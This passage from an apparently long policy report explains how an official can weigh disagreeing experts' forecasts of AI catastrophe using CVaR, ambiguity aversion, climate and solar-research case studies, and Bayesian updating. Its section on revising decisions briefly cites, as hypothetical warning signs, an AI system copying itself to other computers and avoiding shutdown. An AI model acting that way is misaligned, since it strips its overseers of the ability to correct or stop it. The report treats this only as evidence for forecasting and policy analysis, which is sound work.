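d(variance)/d*a* = 2 × Cov(*p*, *p′*).

The covariance is negative when the experts with the highest probabilities also expect those probabilities to fall fastest. The two camps' forecasts start 88 points apart. Safety research widens that gap to 89.5 points and gets less credit under pessimism, while the emergency plan narrows it to 86.5 and gets more.

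With more than two experts, however, the variance test can fail. Suppose three equally weighted experts give probabilities of 1, 30 and 60 per cent, and a measure lowers these to 1, 28 and 59.8. The variance falls slightly, but the measure's benefit is only 0.48 percentage points under the smooth model with an exponential curve, at the setting that matched *k* = 2 on the ten-expert panel, compared with 0.73 under the average. The benefit is smaller because the model shifts weight to the highest forecast, while most of the reduction is in the middle one. The same paper gives a stricter condition that works for any number of experts, which is that experts with higher probabilities must expect larger falls.

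The data came from a 2007 study in which Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed 12 leading climate scientists about the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northwards. The scientists estimated how likely different amounts of global warming between 2000 and 2100 were to cause the circulation to collapse or make a collapse unavoidable. A collapse meant a loss of more than 90 per cent of the circulation's strength, which could raise the sea by up to a metre in parts of the North Atlantic.

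One scientist did not answer the question, and three gave a probability of zero at every level of warming. For 2 °C of warming, four of the others said at least 5 per cent. For 4 °C, three said at least 40 per cent. For 6 °C, four said at least 50 per cent, and two of those said 90. The experts disagreed much more at higher temperatures, so cutting emissions would reduce their disagreement. Berger and colleagues partly built this pattern into their curves by setting every expert's probability to zero at zero warming, but the answers themselves also spread out as the temperature rises.

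They assumed that a collapse would permanently remove 20 per cent of GDP, on top of ordinary climate damage. This is the average loss in past economic catastrophes, meaning those that cost at least 10 per cent of GDP. They call its use for climate change "rather speculative". They gave each expert equal weight and put the curves into DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, with the collapse either happening or not in 2100.

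The table gives some of their results. In the first column, a higher number means stronger aversion. When the two numbers are equal, the decision-maker treats disagreement like any other risk, as someone who averages the experts' forecasts would.

| Aversion to risk / to disagreement | Extra cut in emissions, 2010–2100 | Social cost of carbon, 2015 (dollars per tonne of CO₂) | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
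| Model without a collapse | 0% | 17.7 | 3.1 °C |
| 0 / 0 | 13.4% | 20.4 | 2.91 °C |
| 1 / 1 | 15.3% | 20.8 | 2.89 °C |
| 1 / 10 | 18.8% | 21.5 | 2.84 °C |
| 10 / 1 | 32.2% | 24.4 | 2.65 °C |
| 10 / 10 | 42.4% | 27.0 | 2.50 °C |

Including the possibility of a collapse accounts by itself for a cut of 13.4 per cent. With both aversions starting at 1, a tenfold increase in aversion to disagreement adds 3.5 percentage points to the cut, while a tenfold increase in aversion to risk adds about 17. Aversion to disagreement leads to more abatement here, but it is not the main reason for it.

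The effect also depends heavily on the assumed loss. With risk aversion set at 4, raising aversion to disagreement from 0 to 10 increases abatement by 8.1 per cent in the standard case. The increase is only 1.3 per cent if a collapse costs 10 per cent of GDP, but 19.8 per cent if it costs 30 per cent. The model does not include learning before 2100, and Berger and colleagues concede that few estimates exist of how averse people are to disagreement.

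Heal and Millner report that their related study with Simon Dietz, on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, also found that ambiguity aversion can raise or lower the best level of abatement. The direction depends on whether the models in which abatement has the largest benefit are also those in which a little more of it helps most. In their simulations with DICE, ambiguity aversion made abatement more valuable, sometimes dramatically.

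### Fourteen experts on solar research

Athanassoglou and Bosetti's study of solar energy is closer to an AI safety budget in one respect, because the experts disagreed about what the spending would achieve. In a survey conducted in 2010 and 2011, 16 European experts estimated what solar electricity would cost in 2030 if the European Union kept its research spending at 165 million dollars every five years, raised it by half, or doubled it. They gave a low, middle and high estimate for each level of spending. They also gave the probabilities that the cost would fall below 11.3, 5.5 and 3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

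The researchers asked the 16 experts for the same belief in two ways and went back to those whose answers were inconsistent. Two still gave answers that broke the rules of probability, so the analysis used the other 14.

An economic model converted each possible cost into a benefit for European consumers up to 2100. The benefit was zero above 8 cents, about 12 billion dollars at 7 cents, and about 151 billion at 3 cents. Athanassoglou and Bosetti then subtracted the cost of the research, counting each dollar spent as four dollars of lost opportunities elsewhere. The next table shows the expected net payoff under equal weights, and its lowest and highest values across all possible weightings of the experts.

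| Research spending | Cost (billions of dollars) | Equal weights | Worst weighting | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current level | 3.7 | 1.4 | −3.7 | 22.7 |
| Raised by half | 5.5 | 7.8 | −5.5 | 33.3 |
| Doubled | 7.4 | about 20 | −7.4 | 70.9 |

Under the worst weighting, the money spent is lost, because the most sceptical expert expects essentially no benefit at any of the three spending levels. The maxmin rule would therefore favour the cheapest option, which is to keep spending at its current level. This is the same fatalism as with the two camps, now in a real panel, although the pessimists here doubted the technology rather than feared a catastrophe.

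Less extreme caution led to the opposite recommendation. Athanassoglou and Bosetti ranked the options by a weighted average of their best and worst payoffs, and varied both the weight on the worst payoff and how far the experts' weights could depart from equality. Doubling the spending ranked first over a very wide range of settings. Keeping spending at its current level ranked first only if the decision-maker could ignore most of the experts and cared almost entirely about the worst case. Raising spending by half never ranked first.

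The ranking held for many subsets of the experts, but three of the 14 disagreed with the rest. When the analysis used only their forecasts, raising spending by half was usually best and doubling it never was. An official could easily have picked a small panel on which those three formed the majority.

The study also shows that measuring disagreement in the wrong units can mislead. As research spending rose, the experts' forecasts of the cost of solar power moved closer together, but the range of possible payoffs widened, because a small difference in cost changes the payoff far more at 4 cents than at 12. Someone who looked only at the cost forecasts would have wrongly concluded that doubling the budget reduced the disagreement that mattered.

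### What carries over to AI

Neither study used CVaR, so their numbers do not show what a capped rule would recommend. The variance test is exact for Athanassoglou and Bosetti's distance limit, which uses the standard deviation, unless that limit is too loose. It is not exact under the CVaR cap, where the official has to compare the cuts expected by the experts who hold the weight with the average cut. For the three experts at 1, 30 and 60 per cent, a cap factor of 3 gives a credit of only 0.2 points, even though the variance falls.

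One result from Berger and colleagues carries over in full. If experts agree on how much a measure lowers the probability of catastrophe and disagree only about how bad it would be, pessimism never reduces the value of prevention. This is because the capped rule then multiplies the agreed reduction by a pessimistic estimate of the loss, which is at least as large as the average estimate.

The climate results are weaker evidence that disagreement about the probability of an AI catastrophe favours more spending. Climate experts largely agree that little warming means little risk, so abatement moves them towards agreement. The nearest equivalent for AI is a measure that stops dangerous systems from being built, since even very worried experts may expect little danger if it works. Experts have no similar agreement about research to make powerful systems safe. Growiec and Prettner note that some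 people think current methods cannot align such systems at all, and those people would expect little benefit from the research, however likely they thought a catastrophe was.

The pessimistic adjustment in the Atlantic study was also small. With aversions of 1 to risk and 10 to disagreement, the decision-maker acted as though the probability of collapse were 7.2 per cent, when the experts' average was 6.2 per cent. On the ten-expert panel, expert-level CVaR gives nearly twice the average at α = 0.5 and almost four times the average at α = 0.8. An official who cites the climate studies to support a large AI safety budget is relying on a less pessimistic rule than CVaR and on a loss of 20 per cent of GDP, which is far short of extinction.

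The official can reuse the solar study's approach of asking experts for forecasts at several levels of spending, and for the same belief in two forms. But solar experts could draw on decades of falling prices, and an economic model could put a value on each further fall. AI experts have no comparable record of how much safety spending reduces the risk of catastrophe, so their second forecast will probably be even less reliable than their first.

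### A checklist for the official

1. Describe the measure precisely, including its start date and what will happen without it.
2. Ask every expert for the probability of catastrophe with and without the measure, and keep each pair of answers together.
3. Ask the same questions about the whole package of measures, in case its parts work only in combination.
4. Express the cost as a share of the loss from a catastrophe.
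5. Find the worst weighting separately for each option.
6. Compare the cuts that the most worried experts expect with the average cut. If theirs are smaller, tell the minister that a more cautious rule will support less spending on this measure.
7. Report the decision under the average forecast, expert-level CVaR and the worst credible forecast, together with the highest cost at which each rule would still adopt the measure.

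## Revising the decision as forecasts change

The minister will need to revise the decision when new evidence arrives, such as a finding that an AI system can copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. Such evidence can change both each expert's forecast and the weight each expert deserves. Updating both takes only simple arithmetic. The harder problem is that the capped rule, when reapplied, may reject the plan it recommended before.

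### Updating the forecasts and the weights

Argument alone seldom changes experts' forecasts. It hardly changed participants' forecasts in the 2023 study, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result after four months of discussion.

Events may bring disputed forecasts closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change the minds of their sceptical and concerned participants. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if this were demonstrated, and the concerned participants would worry less if it were not. The answer should narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between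 the median pair of participants by only about 1.2 points.

The same event can move the weights much further. To show how informative a question can be, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a concerned participant whose forecast would move from 25 per cent to 29.7 per cent after one answer and to 6.2 per cent after the other, and a sceptic whose forecast would move from 1 per cent to 3.37 or 0.41 per cent. Suppose both examples refer to the same warning sign, which the concerned participant thought 80 per cent likely and the sceptic 20 per cent likely.

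Under Bayes' rule, the official multiplies each expert's base weight by the probability that expert gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. If the two experts start with equal weights and the sign appears, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the new weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

| | Before | Sign appears | No sign by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned expert's forecast | 25% | 29.7% | 6.2% |
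| Sceptic's forecast | 1% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Concerned expert's base weight | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average forecast | 13% | 24.4% | 1.6% |
| Expert-level CVaR, *k* = 1.5 | 19% | 29.7% | 2.1% |

With the old weights, the average would have risen only to 16.5 per cent after the sign, so about two thirds of the increase comes from the change in weights. After this one successful prediction, the concerned expert's weight is 0.8, which is above 1 − α (here about 0.67), so the cap stops working and the capped rule becomes the worst-forecast rule.

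Bayes' rule applies only if the base weights express the official's belief about which expert is right. It also raises the concerned expert's weight for predicting the sign, although that expert may still be wrong about whether the sign leads to catastrophe. The official must not treat related signs as independent evidence. If the official applied the same fourfold advantage once for each of three findings with a common cause, the concerned expert's weight would reach 98 per cent. To avoid this, the official should ask each expert in advance how likely each sign is, given the signs that came before it.

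### How the capped rule reverses its own plan

Suppose four experts have equal weights, and each is certain that a different one of four states is the true one. The official uses α = 0.5, so *k* is 2. A warning sign will appear only in states 1 and 2. If it appears, the official can wait or restrict AI development, with the losses shown below. If it does not appear, the loss is zero.

| Plan if the sign appears | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
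|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Restrict | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Before the sign, CVaR is the average of the two largest losses in each row, which is 5 for waiting and 6 for restricting. The official therefore plans to wait.

If the sign appears, it rules out states 3 and 4, and the two remaining experts have a weight of 0.5 each. The worst half of the cases is now a single state, so waiting scores 10 and restricting scores 6. The official therefore abandons the plan to wait and restricts instead, even though the plan already accounted for the sign. An official who used the average would wait both before and after the sign, because waiting has an expected loss of 2.5 before it, compared with 3 for restricting, and 5 after it, compared with 6.

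The reversal happens because the official applies the cap twice. Before the sign appears, a reweighting that makes the sign certain has to double the probabilities of both state 1 and state 2, so the official cannot favour one over the other. After the sign appears, the official applies the cap to the updated weights and can move all the weight to state 2.

Sometimes the official will abandon the plan whatever the news. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, describe a process with two steps, each of which goes up or down. The decision-maker loses 100 if the steps go in different directions. If one expert gives each step a 40 per cent chance of going up and another gives it 60 per cent, both put the chance of this loss at 48 per cent. The expected loss is therefore 48 however the official weights the experts, and the official prefers the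 gamble to a certain loss of 50.

After an upward step, the expert who thinks downward steps more likely puts the chance of a mixed result at 60 per cent, and the other expert puts it at 40 per cent. Bayes' rule cuts the first expert's weight from 0.5 to 0.4, but expert-level CVaR with *k* = 2 can double that weight to 0.8. The CVaR is then 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56, so the official now prefers the certain loss. After a downward step, the experts swap roles and the CVaR is again 56.

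Switching to another coherent risk measure would not easily solve the problem. Shapiro and Li note that, among coherent measures that depend only on the probabilities of the losses, only the expected loss and the worst possible loss can be built stage by stage from measures of the same kind.

### Broken promises and unwelcome information

A government may want to announce how it will respond to a particular sign, so that AI developers and other countries can prepare. In the four-state example, the official would promise to wait and then impose restrictions. But if restrictions are the gamble, perhaps because they might let less careful developers take the lead, the labels in the table are swapped. The official then promises to restrict and backs out as soon as the sign appears. Anyone who knows the rule can predict this, so the promise will have little effect.

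An official who foresees the reversal may also prefer not to look for the sign. Without a safety evaluation, the official waits, and CVaR today is 5. With an evaluation, the official will restrict if the sign appears, which raises today's CVaR to 6. The official would accept a certain extra loss of up to 1 to cancel the evaluation. Someone who minimises expected loss never has a reason to do this, because they expect to do at least as well with free information as without it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint that ambiguity aversion makes people avoid information therefore applies to the capped rule.

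### Whether the worst-forecast rule has the same problem

Under the maxmin rule, waiting has a loss of 10 and restricting a loss of 6, both before and after the sign, so the rule favours restricting each time. It is consistent here only because each expert is certain of one state, which makes the worst forecast the same as the worst possible outcome. In the two-step gamble, where the experts are less certain, the worst forecast is a loss of 48 beforehand and 60 afterwards. An official who could accept a certain loss of 50 instead would therefore choose the gamble beforehand and the certain loss afterwards.

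Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, give a similar example about climate policy. Experts agree there is a one-in-three chance that the climate will respond weakly to carbon dioxide, but have no information about how the other two thirds divide between a medium and a strong response. One policy succeeds if the response is weak or strong, and another succeeds if it is medium or strong. The first policy's worst-case chance of success is one third and the second's is two thirds, so the government chooses the second. If research then rules out a strong response, the first policy's worst-case chance is still one third but the second's falls to zero, and the government switches to the first. If research instead shows that the response will be strong, both policies succeed. The government therefore chose a policy that it would not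 strictly prefer after either research result.

An official who adopts the most worried expert's probabilities and keeps following that expert avoids reversals, because expected loss under one expert's updated beliefs is consistent over time. But reversals can return if news makes another expert the most worried and the official switches to that expert.

### Committing to the original plan

One reply is to choose an action now for every possible sign and keep to that plan even if a later recalculation would favor a different action. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, show that the original CVaR sets one limit on pessimism for the whole sequence of events. Reweighting can multiply the probability of what happens at each step, but the product of these factors along any path cannot exceed *k*. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR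 Decompositions* (2025) calls this limit a "perturbation budget".

In the four-state example, a worst-case reweighting can double the probability of the sign from 0.5 to 1, which is the full factor of 2 allowed. After the sign, *k* is therefore 1, and waiting remains the better choice, with an expected loss of 5 against 6 for the alternative. Commitment also removes the reason to avoid the evaluation, since the official will wait whatever the result.

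But the plan makes the official less cautious after bad news and more cautious after good news. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with a 5 per cent chance of disaster at each step. A decision-maker who starts with a cap factor of about 3.3 has to raise it to 3.8 after one safe step and to 4.5 after two. A minister would struggle to explain to the public why the government grew more pessimistic with each safe year and less pessimistic once a warning sign appeared. A later government could also repeal the plan, and no plan covers a warning sign that nobody thought of.

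Consistency is also a weak argument for any particular plan. Shapiro and Li show that, under mild conditions, one can construct later risk measures that make a given plan consistent, as long as no other plan is better in every case. An official could use this method to justify many different plans.

### Applying CVaR afresh at every stage

The official can instead work backwards, computing CVaR at the last stage, treating the result as a loss at the stage before, and so on. In the four-state example, the official knows that after the sign, waiting will score 10 and restricting will score 6, and so plans from the start to restrict.

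Applying CVaR at every stage multiplies the cap on how much it can raise a probability. With *k* = 2, each stage can at most double the probability, so five stages allow a total factor of 2⁵ = 32. Suppose a catastrophe requires five failures in a row, each with a 30 per cent chance, which gives a probability of 0.24 per cent. A single application of outcome-level CVaR doubles this to 0.49 per cent. Applying it at every stage raises the chance of each failure to 60 per cent and the total to 7.8 per cent. Chow and colleagues call such repeated measures very conservative, because the worst can happen at every step. In an example from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), the method with *k* = 10 leads to choosing a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

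The result therefore depends on how often the official reviews the decision, even if the evidence is the same. But more reviews do not always make the result more pessimistic, as Iancu and colleagues point out. If each of five years carries a 1 per cent risk of failure and a single failure is enough for catastrophe, applying the method every year doubles each year's risk and gives a total of 9.6 per cent, while applying it once to the whole period gives 9.8 per cent.

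Reweighting experts at every stage doesn't change the probabilities they agree on, but it can treat a different expert as the pessimist each time. The two AI experts discussed earlier agree on a 9 per cent risk for different reasons, and applying expert-level CVaR once leaves that figure unchanged. Suppose one gives dangerous systems a 90 per cent chance of appearing and the safeguards a 10 per cent chance of failing if they do, and the other reverses those figures.

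If dangerous systems appear, the expert who predicted them gets a weight of 0.9. With *k* = 2, the other expert's weight can double from 0.1 to 0.2, so the chance that the safeguards fail is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26 per cent. At the earlier stage, all the weight can go to the expert who gives dangerous systems a 90 per cent chance. The total risk is then 0.9 × 26, or about 23 per cent, higher than either expert's forecast. The method raises the risk this way whether or not each expert knows more about the part that worries them.

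A milder approach uses CVaR at some stages and ordinary averages at the others. Iancu and colleagues show that such combinations are consistent and never give a higher value than a single application of CVaR. If the official averages over whether the sign appears and applies CVaR only afterwards, waiting scores 5 and restricting scores 3, so the official plans to restrict and then does so. However, the official is no longer pessimistic about whether the sign will appear. *COVID-19* (2021), which models the allocation of ventilators, uses a measure called expected conditional value-at-risk because it is consistent over time.

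Even under a consistent measure, a plan can be optimal and still include a needlessly bad choice in some situations. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) shows that this can happen with both stage-by-stage CVaR and the worst-outcome rule when a worse situation elsewhere determines the overall score. The official can avoid this by choosing the best action in every situation, including those that do not affect the score.

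### Probabilities built to be consistent over time

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, keep the maxmin rule but change the set of probabilities. They prove that decision-makers who satisfy the maxmin axioms at every stage are consistent over time exactly when the set is rectangular and they update every distribution in it by Bayes' rule. A rectangular set contains every distribution that combines one member's probabilities for the next piece of news with any members' probabilities for what follows each possible piece of news.

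Bastianello and colleagues describe this as adding new experts whose forecasts combine parts of the old experts' forecasts. For the two experts at 9 per cent, one new expert would combine one's 90 per cent chance of dangerous systems with the other's 90 per cent chance that the safeguards fail. The worst forecast would then rise from 9 to 81 per cent.

Using such a set can also reverse a sensible choice. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on "blue or yellow" has a known two-thirds chance of winning. Suppose the bettor will first learn whether the ball is yellow. If the chance of blue lies between one sixth and one half, Epstein and Schneider's rectangular set lowers the worst-case chance for "blue or yellow" to 44 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for "red or yellow". This reverses the usual preference for "blue or yellow". Bastianello and colleagues show that when the chance of blue can be anything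 from zero to two thirds, the method even favours a bet on red, with a known one-third chance, over "blue or yellow", though every original expert would choose the opposite.

Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency is problematic in the urn example but find it more natural where people form beliefs one step at a time, as in many models of financial markets. Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the bettor first learned whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular and the enlarged one would not. An official would therefore have to know in advance which warning signs could appear and in what order, which would be difficult for AI.

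The method can also remove the cap's protection. In the four-state example, the set of weightings allowed at *k* = 2 is not rectangular, and the smallest rectangular set that contains it includes a weighting that makes state 2 certain. Waiting then scores 10 from the start, as under the maxmin rule. Switching to the smooth ambiguity model would not avoid such restrictions. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes (2023)* cites a result that this model can work stage by stage only with constant absolute ambiguity aversion, which the exponential curve has, and consistency then requires a further condition on beliefs.

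For an AI trigger, commitment is the most practical of the three replies, because it keeps the original cap and a trigger is already a promise. Commitment has drawbacks, so the official should first check whether the choice would change after each foreseeable sign. In the four-state example, the reversal occurs only if *k* is between 1.2 and 2.4. With a lower *k*, the official waits both before and after the sign, and with a higher *k*, restricts both times.
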